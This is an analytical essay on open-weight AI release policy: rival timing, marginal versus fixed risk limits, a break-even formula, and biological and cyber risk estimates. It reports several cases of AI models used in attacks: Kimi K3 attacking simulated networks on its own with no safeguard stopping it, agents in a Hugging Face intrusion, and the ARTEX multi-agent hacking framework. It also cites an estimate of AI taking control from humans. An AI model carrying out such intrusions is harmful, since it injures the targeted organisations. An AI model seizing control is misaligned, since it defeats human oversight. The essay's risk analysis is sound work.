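Kimi K3 was the strongest open model in this comparison but was well behind the best closed models. The institutes concluded from its one complete attack that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of these attempts.

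The institutes call these results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They also turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the gap in the table is larger than the gap between Kimi K3 and what criminals could get from the public versions.

If an American developer had published a safe open model in late July with the exploit skills of the closed leaders, nobody could have known how long a rival open model would take to match it. The open frontier was 44 points behind the closed leaders in exploit development, though the developer might have expected a match within weeks if it had judged by the general index.

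The gap to the closed leaders then shrank surprisingly fast. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in August. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match the institutes', so the scores are probably comparable. GLM-5.3 had the same general score as Kimi K3 but scored 22 points higher on exploit development, which cut that gap by about half. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company had not set out to double its predecessor's skill at exploiting them, but that skill also improved because the training rewarded it.

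The formula is close to useless here because it rests on only three open models. The step from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 was about 8 points, and the next step was nearly three times as large. A developer could predict that exploit skills in open models will improve, but could hardly predict when they will reach a given level.

### How dependable the supply of rivals is

Every model that took the lead in 2026 came from Moonshot or Z.ai. If Moonshot had released no models and everyone else had kept to the same dates, a model as capable as Kimi K2.5 would have appeared ten weeks later, with GLM-5.1, and one as capable as Kimi K3 about a month later, with GLM-5.3. A developer in Moonshot's position could fairly say that a rival was close behind.

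If Z.ai's models are also excluded, the wait for an open model as capable as Kimi K3 could grow from weeks to as long as four months. Amazon's Ergo would have reached that level by 1 December. Kimi K3 matched a score that closed models first reached in April, and Ergo matched a higher score that they first reached in June. Another company might have released a comparable model sooner.

The argument can become circular for the same reason. Z.ai and Moonshot can each defend a release by pointing to the other. Each may be right about its own model, but the public would have waited much longer if both had held back.

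Other companies could replace them, but those companies do not always release their strong models openly. Alibaba led the open field for much of late 2025, but Epoch lists Alibaba's later Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's service. Raschka puts the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one. That figure, too, measures a past gap, and on 3 December Amazon was still 14 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index.

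When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were published.

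The two-week delay hardly changes how far anyone else's release would advance the open frontier. Moonshot routinely takes about that long to publish weights after launching a service. It planned to publish Kimi K3's weights after 11 days, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's came out after 12. The delay matters more as a sign that an open developer may treat cyber ability as a reason to wait, and the next wait could be longer. Z.ai also moved from the permissive MIT licence for GLM-5.2 to its own for GLM-5.3, and the new licence requires a security review for users above a $10 billion threshold (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Criminals will ignore a licence, so the change does little to limit what attackers can get.

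Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit malicious use. The published model reportedly solves 81% of the problems on a hard test of exploit development, compared with 90.5% for the unrestricted version. These are the company's own figures, and the published model is still quite capable. But by these figures, the leading open developer had a model that was stronger at cyber and chose not to publish it. A safe developer that released a model at the higher level could not claim that Moonshot was about to do the same. The figures also don't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has overtaken GLM-5.3 in cyber, because the two companies report different tests.

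Governments could interrupt the supply of open models more abruptly. In August the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them, Axios reported, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open models with near-leading cyber skills would speed up the threat. By September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla. An American ban would mainly remove American rivals. Chinese restrictions would affect the leading open models more, since Moonshot and Z.ai are both based in Beijing and one decision there could stop both. Commercial pressure could have a similar effect more slowly. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and by July was worth about $65 billion, on 2025 revenue of only $105 million. Its investors may eventually want it to charge for its best model instead of giving it away.

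A developer that justifies its release by what rivals would publish anyway should therefore account for the chance that they stop publishing. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 90% chance that another company matches its model in 3 months and a 10% chance that nobody does for two years. The expected advance is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 24, or 5.1 months, and almost half of it comes from the unlikely case. A developer that quotes only the usual wait in effect treats the chance of a long delay as zero.

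## Whether one open release speeds up the next

A developer that denies premise 4 says that existing open models already offer the capability, or that a rival will soon publish it. Both replies assume that other companies will release their models on the same dates whatever this developer does. If its release leads them to release sooner, the replies understate its effect.

Suppose again that a safe model scores 110, the best open model scores 100, and a rival would reach 110 in four months. From 110, the open field gains 14 points a year, and the danger threshold is 120. If rivals learn nothing from the safe model, they reach 120 in about 13 months, the same as if the developer had withheld it. The advance lasts four months and then disappears. If they can build on the safe model straight away, they start from 110 and reach 120 in about 9 months. Although the safe model was well below the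 danger threshold, its release led rivals to cross it four months sooner.

### Small steps that add up

A test of marginal risk compares a new model with what people can already download. Each model that passes joins the comparison for the next one, so the test gets easier over time even if no company copies or races another. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in the paper that supported the release of gpt-oss. They wrote that a series of open releases could push the frontier to "high or critical levels", the two upper grades in OpenAI's risk framework, without any one release making a clear jump. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the same point, that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one even though each release looks acceptable by itself.

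Suppose the best open model scores 100 and the danger threshold is 120. Several labs hold stronger, unpublished models, and a rule lets them release anything up to 4 points above the current best open model. If one of the labs releases a model at that limit every six weeks, open models would reach the threshold after five releases, or about 30 weeks.

| Weeks from the start | Best open model under the rule | Best open model at 14 points a year |
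|---|---|---|
| 6 | 104 | 101.6 |
| 12 | 108 | 103.2 |
| 18 | 112 | 104.8 |
| 24 | 116 | 106.5 |
| 30 | 120 | 108.1 |

The fifth release reaches the threshold after 30 weeks, or about 7 months. At the old speed of 14 points a year, open models would have taken about 17 months, so the public gets the dangerous capability about 10 months early. Every developer followed the rule, because each could show that its model was only 4 points better than one already in circulation. A 4-point gain is 3.4 months of progress at the old speed (12 × 4 ÷ 14), and five such gains add up to 17 months.

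The real open frontier has also moved in small steps. All five changes of leader on Epoch AI's index up to April 2026 would have passed a 4-point test, though this doesn't show that such a test sped anything up. The example depends on labs that have much stronger models and want to publish them, and most of the labs with the strongest models sell access instead. The Manhattan Institute's bargain could change that, because under it those labs would regularly publish strong open versions. If the independent evaluators it requires compared each model only with the last one, the result could be a pattern like the one in the table.

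One way to repair the marginal test is to use a baseline that earlier releases cannot raise. If the rule allowed 4 points above the old trend instead of 4 points above the latest model, the open frontier could never run more than 3.4 months ahead of that trend, however many labs used the allowance. It would reach 120 after about 14 months. But the trend without the releases is a guess that gets less reliable every year, and the repaired rule would only delay the frontier from reaching 120.

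### Building on a published model

Companies build on one another's open models. One of the uncensored models that Wallace and colleagues cite began as a small Llama model from Meta. DeepSeek trained it on the outputs of its own much larger R1, and somebody else then removed the refusals and put the result online. A version based on Alibaba's Qwen was made the same way. Perplexity, an American AI search company, further trained R1 itself and published the result. Its research tool, released a few weeks after R1, apparently ran on R1 with web browsing added. The American adaptations of Chinese models in 2026 are further examples.

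These cases mostly spread capability to more people without raising the maximum capability of open models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters that imitates R1 is weaker than R1, but it runs on ordinary hardware. Nobody has shown that any of the leading open models since May 2025 started from another company's weights.

Ideas about model design spread more easily than weights, and they can spread without an open release. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026), an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, traces one such idea. Academics did much of the work on Gated Delta Networks, a design introduced in late 2024. Moonshot developed a similar method, described it in a paper and used it in Kimi K3. Alibaba switched its latest Qwen models to a related design, and Nvidia's recent Nemotron models use a more distantly related one. Moonshot says its method and several other changes made K3's training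 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. Rivals could have read about the method in Moonshot's paper even if the company had kept K3's weights private.

A developer can also publish weights without giving away new methods. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that OpenAI had built gpt-oss only from publicly known components. OpenAI wanted to protect the techniques behind its paid models. Withholding those techniques also limits what rivals can learn about building the next open model, although they can still use the published one.

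Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, is the most direct way to use one open release to build the next. A rival can run an open model on its own machines and generate as much training text as it likes, whereas the developer of a closed model can look for customers who collect outputs on an industrial scale and close their accounts. The rival also chooses which outputs to train on, so the new model need not inherit the old one's refusals. Interconnects points out that the new model can outperform the old one.

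How much this speeds up the open field is uncertain, partly because companies also distil closed models. Inc. Russia reports that the White House accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of Anthropic's model. Lambert, however, thinks distillation from American models contributed relatively little to K3. Distilling a published model helps rivals most in subjects where it is far ahead of what they already have. A safe model with a big lead would therefore attract more users and also help competitors more when they distil it.

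Scott Alexander makes the best case that reuse matters little. In a footnote to his Astral Codex Ten essay, he recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open. At the time, he and others imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who had them become a leading developer. Progress turned out to depend on huge amounts of computing. People who download a model today, he writes, "can use it but not improve upon it".

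OpenAI's tests support Alexander's point about attackers, since well-funded retraining barely improved gpt-oss at cyber tasks. His point is weaker for companies. Moonshot and Z.ai both reached the top by further training models they already had, and another company with similar resources could try that with published weights. A company with computing power and skilled staff but no strong base model would gain the most. A safe release could then add a new competitor for the lead, although the companies that have led so far seem not to have needed such a release.

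### Did DeepSeek prompt gpt-oss?

Companies may also hurry because a rival has embarrassed them or taken their customers. OpenAI's return to open models is the best-known example. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about opening its models. In March he hinted at a release, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August.

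OpenAI told journalists that gpt-oss was a proactive effort to give users what they wanted. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on open AI made in the United States. Goldman calls the release a clear strategic response to open competition. The timing and Altman's remark make it likely that DeepSeek influenced the decision, but they do not show that OpenAI would have released no open model otherwise.

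OpenAI considered an open release long before R1. In October 2022 Altman emailed its board that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had recently released a popular open image model. The email became public in Musk v. Altman, and the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced part of it on his blog.

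Altman's reasoning in the email contradicts the idea that one release speeds up the next. He thought an open release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes it harder for new projects to raise money. If he was right, a safe open model could delay its rivals. The developer's replies to premise 4 would then overstate how soon those rivals would have matched it.

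OpenAI did not publish the model he described, so his theory went untested. According to Lambert's timeline of open models, Meta released the first LLaMA less than five months after the email. A start-up that depends on investors might have given up if OpenAI had published its model first, but Meta could pay for LLaMA out of its own profits. Moonshot and Z.ai do depend on investors, so a strong free American model might hurt them. But according to Interconnects, Chinese companies initially opened their models to win users, attention and feedback, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. A new competitor there could give them more reason to publish their best work.

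In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss added little to the open frontier. R1 may have led OpenAI to change its release policy, but if so, the change gave the public little new capability.

### The releases after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and American companies reacted within days. The announcement triggered the industry letter in defence of open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from its closed Muse Spark, and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in an accompanying essay that the goal should be for American open models "to be the best globally". When Muse Spark Open came out in October, The Indian Express also interpreted it as a response to China's growing influence in the field.

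However, Meta promised open models three months before anyone outside Moonshot could use K3, so K3 cannot have caused that promise. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April, Zuckerberg said that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) also notes that Axios reported in April that Meta planned to return to open releases.

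Meta also had reasons unrelated to China. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta wanted to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Lambert says in his lecture that large companies have a more general motive, because they profit when the products that go with their own become cheap. Meta earns its money from advertising, so cheap AI models could help it.

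After April, Meta changed which model it was willing to publish. Earlier in the year, it had declined to release Muse Spark's weights because of safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Competition or better safeguards could explain the reversal. The release of K3 could also explain it, because once K3's weights were public, a version of Muse Spark added less to what people could already download. Under a marginal test, release could therefore be unacceptable in April but acceptable in August, even though the model had become more capable.

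Alibaba reacted faster, announcing on the weekend after K3's launch that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. According to Interconnects, Alibaba had until then sold its largest models only through its cloud service. Training a model of that size takes longer than three days, so K3 can only have affected the decision to publish it or the timing of the announcement. Even that is uncertain, because Xi Jinping had publicly committed China to open-source AI in a speech the same week.

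Some companies responded by cutting prices instead, as DeepSeek and MiniMax did in October. Chinese open models had earlier led American firms to charge less and build cheaper models, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*. Lower prices let more people use existing capabilities but don't advance the open frontier.

The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that one open release leads to another. Strong open rivals probably push some companies to publish models they have already built and might have kept closed. None of these cases shows a company training a more capable model because a rival had published one. Developers of open models already compete with each other, so a safe release may add little pressure, though it would add more if the safe model were far ahead.

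### Ball's argument that open models slow progress

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks open models slow AI progress as a whole. "Open-weight models are inherently decelerationist," he wrote on X after K3's launch, and he was surprised that people who want faster progress were so excited about them. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that much of the reaction was to another claim in the post, that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism".

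According to Interconnects, strong open models would slow progress by cutting closed developers' profit margins, leaving them less to spend on their next models. Investors who expect lower profits would also put in less money, so data centre construction would slow and the most powerful models would arrive later. Lambert agrees with Ball about the mechanism and welcomes the delay, because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities. He doubts the effect is strong enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming two of the world's most valuable companies.

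The first step of the argument is well supported. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a fifth of what Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Inc. Russia. Coinbase's chief executive said the company had halved its AI spending after switching to Kimi and GLM models.

The later steps have much less support. Inc. Russia, citing Fortune, reports that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after K3's launch, which suggests that some investors expected lower spending on chips. But hours before K3's weights were released, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was in talks to back about $250 billion of financing for an Ohio data centre that OpenAI would lease. The Signal (2026), an AI newsletter, puts the whole project at more than $500 billion. Neither the share price nor the talks settle the matter, because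 a share price reflects what investors expect, and companies negotiate projects of that size for months, so the talks had probably begun before K3. If Ball is right, the effect should appear later, in smaller funding rounds and cancelled construction.

The investor Tunguz expects competition to speed up innovation. He points out that OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models and that Moonshot has developed a new architecture. He also wrote in the summer of 2026 that Anthropic was about to report its first profitable quarter, which would be surprising if margins were collapsing. But his examples are mostly about efficiency, and companies under price pressure could become more efficient while spending less on the next big model.

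Even if Ball is right about open models in general, his argument gives little support for releasing a safe one. Chinese models have already pushed prices down, and another open model adds to that pressure mainly by taking customers from closed services. If a safe model instead took users from less safe open models, as the displacement proposal intends, it would barely reduce closed developers' income.

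The slowdown would also come later than the harm it is supposed to offset. Suppose a release brings every later open model forward by four months. To cancel that, progress would have to slow by 25% for a capability that is a year away after the release, or by 14% for one that is two years away. Ball's mechanism also acts on closed developers first. If they slow down while open developers keep their pace, the gap between them shrinks, and Lambert regards that gap as society's natural buffer against the risks of open models.

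### Fixed limits on absolute risk

Small advances add up because each release raises the baseline for judging the next. A limit that doesn't depend on what others have published avoids this problem, at least for developers who keep to it. In the five-release example, suppose all the labs agree to publish nothing above 115, which leaves a margin below the danger threshold of 120. The first three releases pass, with scores of 104, 108 and 112. The fourth scores 116 and fails, even though it is no bigger a step than the others.

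The most developed version for open models is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai, so a company that has led the open field helped to set the terms. The framework sorts models into zones:

- Green: the developer may publish the weights. The risk has to remain acceptable even for versions whose safeguards somebody has removed.
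- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages, or gives access only to vetted researchers or through its own service.
- Red: the model has crossed a red line in a domain such as cyber attacks or biological threats, and the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

The red-zone rule applies even to a model that only matches one already available. Under the framework, an open model should also count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer cannot supervise its use. Developers have to judge a model by what a well-resourced group could make it do by retraining it.

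These limits can change, because the framework calls for judging a model's capability together with where people will use it, who might misuse it and how well society can withstand the harm. A capability that crosses the line one year can therefore fall below it later if defences have improved. That is reasonable, because the danger threshold does move, but a developer that wants to publish can always argue that society has become more resilient.

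People also disagree about where the limit should be. In July 2026 Lambert wrote that releasing the weights of Claude Mythos, whose skill at finding security flaws had alarmed many people, would have had relatively minor bad effects at that time. He called the risks over-hyped but accepted that much stronger models would bring greater risks. He might accept a much higher limit than Anthropic would.

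Most limits so far depend on the developer's consent. Zuckerberg says Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releases and check whether models meet them, according to Axios. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, Axios reports. An American law requiring such tests would do little to restrict what Moonshot and Z.ai publish from Beijing.

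China itself could restrict the release of open models. Since 16 October 2026 it has required registration for the export of certain AI technologies, including some open-weight models, according to Inc. Russia. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro later that month, it was unclear whether the rule would cover the model's weights. Registration gives the authorities a chance to stop a release, though it does not test whether the model is safe.

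### Displacement under a fixed limit

A fixed limit on what a safe developer releases restricts how long it can lead the open field. If the open frontier is at 100 and rises by 14 points a year, a developer that publishes nothing above 115 can stay in front for at most about 13 months. Six months later, if rivals ignore the limit, its best permitted model is 7 points behind. It can still compete on price, licence and support, but it loses the users who insist on the best model while rival models are approaching the danger threshold.

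The developer will then be under pressure to raise its limit. Once a rival has published a model that scores 120, a second such model gives attackers almost nothing new, and it might draw honest users to a safer product. If the developer raises the limit, the limit has become another marginal test, and the least careful company decides what everyone publishes. If the developer keeps the limit, users of the most capable open models have no equally capable safe alternative.

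Separate limits for each dangerous domain would leave more room for displacement. Kimi K3.1 Pro became the most capable open model overall even though Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from its training, which weakened but did not eliminate its cyber skill. A safe developer could likewise lead in office work or mathematics while keeping its model below a strict limit on virology ability, which few customers would miss. The conflict is harder to avoid in cyber, because a strict limit there would also hold back the coding ability that programmers pay for.

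## Weighing earlier access against safer use

A developer that publishes a leading open model is counting on enough people using it in place of a less safe one. Premise 5 of the objection is that the harm from earlier access outweighs the gain from safer use. A simple rule shows how much earlier access a given amount of displacement can offset. The rule is only an illustration and uses invented numbers.

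### A break-even rule

Publishing the model does more good than harm if

s × L × d > A × h

where

- s is the share of ordinary use that moves from less safe open models to the safer one
- L is the number of months the safer model keeps that share
- d is the harm avoided each month if all ordinary use moved
- A is the advance in months
- h is the harm that unrestricted access to the new capability adds each month.

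Both harms need the same unit, such as dollars or expected deaths (the deaths an event would cause multiplied by its probability).

Suppose s is 0.3, L is 6, d is 5 and h is 10. The gain from safer use is s × L × d, or 9, and the break-even advance is s × L × d ÷ h, or 0.9 months. The developer should publish if the release brings the capability forward by half a month, when the harm from earlier access is 5, but not if it brings it forward by two months, when the harm is 20.

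If the model is past the danger threshold and h is 100, people gain as much from safer use as before, but the break-even advance falls to 0.09 months, or less than three days. Nobody can predict a rival's release date that precisely, so in practice the developer would have to wait until the rival had published.

Other companies have typically taken about eight weeks to match the leading open model's general ability. If eight weeks is a fair estimate of the advance, the loss at the lower value of h is about 18, twice the gain. The release would pass only if h were below 5.

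L and A are also connected, because a rival that catches up ends the advance and gives the safe model's users a reason to leave. If they all left immediately, L would equal A and the rule would reduce to s × d > h. In the example, s × d is 1.5 and h is 10, so the release would fail the test however short the advance was. To pass, the model has to keep its users almost seven times as long as the advance lasts. Even a leading developer therefore depends on price, licence terms and support to keep users after it loses its lead.

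The developer could also publish a model that only matches the open frontier. If that model won 20% of use instead of 30%, the gain would be 6 without advancing the frontier. Leading would add only 3 more, and the break-even advance would drop to 0.3 months, or about nine days.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats h as constant, but the harm depends on how far ahead the model is, how many people can run it and how well prepared the defenders are. The first month of access could be much worse than the fourth if defenders fix flaws in the meantime.

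The comparison also counts only one advance. If rivals build on the published model, later capabilities arrive early too, and each adds its own harm. The comparison should count users who switch from closed services separately, because they may be giving up supervision without moving away from an unsafe model.

An average also doesn't distinguish many small losses from a small chance of a disaster. A thousand companies can repair slightly less secure code, but no one can undo a pandemic. Someone who cares especially about avoiding the worst outcomes will want the gain to exceed the expected harm by a wide margin. Uncertainty about h is a further reason to wait, since a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot take back one it has published.

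The largest omission is on the other side. People also get benefits from open access that have nothing to do with displacing a less safe model. They can study the new model, defend themselves with it and run it without depending on its developer. If v is the monthly value of having these benefits early, the rule becomes

s × L × d > A × (h − v)

A multiplies v as well as h because a rival's model would soon have provided much the same benefits. If v is larger than h, the right-hand side is negative, so the release passes even if it displaces nothing, and a longer advance is better. Much of the public argument about open weights is about whether h is larger than v.

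### Estimates of the harm in biology

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published an estimate in 2025 that can serve as a value of h. He considered open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, make biological weapons. He thought releasing such models would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody releases open models at that level and closed models have good safeguards against this misuse.

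Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt uses COVID-19 as his example, with about 30 million deaths, and thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of such an event by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 takes an increase of about 0.33 points or some deadlier outcomes. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent people want to attempt such an attack, and that number could grow if early incidents get a lot of publicity. Better screening of DNA orders would lower the estimate.

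Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated a lower number for a narrower danger, attacks by individuals or very small groups that start an epidemic. He multiplied estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would spread and how many people would die. He then assumed that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning the attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to about 1%, which added 12,000 expected deaths a year. His 90% range for total deaths with this help was about 1,200 to 305,000.

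Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower median estimates. Dividing the yearly figures by six gives the corresponding figures for a two-month advance.

| Estimate | Added expected deaths a year | Added by a two-month advance |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 100,000 | 16,700 |
| Righetti, if AI also helps people find dangerous viruses | 48,000 | 8,000 |
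| Righetti, main estimate | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers | 6,000 | 1,000 |

These harms apply only to a release that first makes such a capability public. Dividing by six also assumes that attackers can use the model from the first day, although preparing a biological attack may take months.

Righetti values the harm in his main estimate at about $100 billion a year, so a two-month advance would cost about $17 billion. If 30% of use were displaced for six months, d would have to exceed $9 billion a month to offset that. Insecure code, hijacked agents and the other everyday faults of less safe open models would therefore have to cost the world over $100 billion a year. Nobody seems to have estimated d as carefully, so advocates of displacement lack a figure for the main benefit they claim.

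Other expert surveys also show how much h depends on what AI can do for a novice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems. It turned out that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level. Righetti also co-wrote the full study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), so its results are not fully independent of his.

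In the same survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if the strongest models had to stay closed and be protected against jailbreaks, and companies that make DNA to order had to screen their customers and orders. Governments can require the screening whether or not the weights are published, but publishing them gives up the other precautions.

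A later laboratory trial gave some reason to lower these estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while the others also had language models from the summer of 2025, including some with their biology safeguards removed. All three tasks were completed by 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the group with AI. Forecasters had expected 12% and 27%, respectively. After they learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

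The percentages represent roughly five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is also weak evidence about models released a year later. But it does show that a model's high score on a written virology test does not guarantee that people using it will succeed in the lab. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* gives a reason to expect this. It argues that screening and the need for practical expertise, laboratory access and materials limit biological weapons more than a lack of written information does. On this view, h stays low in biology until a model can help people with those obstacles too.

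### Whether safety research could repay the cost

Greenblatt thinks the gains for research on later, larger dangers probably outweigh the deaths he expects, so he does not conclude that developers should keep such models closed. With the weights, researchers outside the big companies can study a model's internal workings, retrain it as they like and use a version that never refuses. He also expects open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do.

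This conclusion depends on how serious he thinks the later dangers are. He puts the chance that AI systems take control from humans at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed by this and other AI dangers at perhaps 20%. With 8 billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If open access caused 100,000 deaths in a year, it would offset them by reducing the 1.6 billion by one part in 16,000. For someone who thinks the later risk is a hundred times lower, the reduction would have to be one part in 160.

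Greenblatt calls the benefit uncertain and does not campaign for such releases, but he thinks people mainly worried about losing control of AI should not campaign against them. He would want the developer to test for biological risk, remove virology from the training data and support better screening of DNA orders. The benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

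He does not extend this argument to more capable models. He thinks open weights will probably do more harm than good once models can either speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or copy themselves and survive without human help. Concern about AI speeding up AI research had grown by July 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

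One person replied to Greenblatt that safety researchers hardly use the largest open models, after looking for safety research based on the weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and finding little. Researchers were instead using models with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters, which are much cheaper to run. If so, a developer could publish good small models, keep its largest one closed and still give researchers most of what they need. Small models reach dangerous levels of biology capability later than large ones. A developer also gives up less by leaving biology out of their training, since customers who want a model for biology would probably choose a larger one anyway.

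Other comments in the same discussion pointed out that researchers do use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, that models of this size can come close to the frontier, and that better tools will make larger ones easier to study. AISI also says that some of its own safety research needs access to weights. The reply therefore describes only research habits in 2025, but it identifies the right test for v, which is what research people can do with the new leading model that they could not do with a smaller or older open one.

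If another open model matches a release within two months, the research gain is also limited. Researchers get at most two extra months with a model of that ability, which is little time to plan, run and publish a study. Attackers with a particular target may be able to use the time better.

### Whether open access helps attackers or defenders

In cybersecurity, open access could reduce harm directly if it helped defenders more than attackers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, says that defenders need models as capable as attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It adds that many teams working with open models will find and repair more flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It also acknowledges that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard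 to trace.

Willison counted 235 companies that had signed by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, somewhat later, OpenAI. Many of them sell the chips, cloud services or software that people use to run open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. But the signers also include security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which know firsthand what defenders need.

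The best example in support of the letter is the July break-in at Hugging Face, where closed models' safeguards blocked the investigation. The staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending any stolen passwords or attack data outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

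Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that defenders benefit from open models, but weaker evidence for advancing the open frontier, because GLM-5.2 was good enough and had already been public for about a month. Hugging Face also says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. If closed developers found a quick way to verify people investigating an attack, open models would lose part of their advantage, although some companies would still want to keep the data on their own machines.

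Attackers use the same generation of models. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, a group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA targeted more than 200 organisations in under two weeks in October 2026. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine of them. The group used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents, while a person gave the instructions. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names DeepSeek and a second commercial model as the models used.

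The campaign does not show that open weights were necessary, because DeepSeek also sells its models as a service and ARTEX can connect to closed ones. However, it does show that open tools are hard to take back once people misuse them. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October, but copies are still circulating.

Dario Amodei answered the letter three days later in a statement for Anthropic. He said the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control over their tools, but he disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more.

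His main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with materials that are easy to get. Developing a vaccine, making it and giving it to everyone takes years even when things go well. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but there is no equivalent for human bodies. The defenders' argument may therefore be right about cyber and wrong about biology, and we can learn little about one from evidence about the other.

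Amodei wants mandatory tests of both open and closed models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He says this would work only if the testing were global and included China. He thinks that may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, and critics accused it of protecting its business. Amodei denies this, and his proposal to test closed models equally is some evidence against the accusation.

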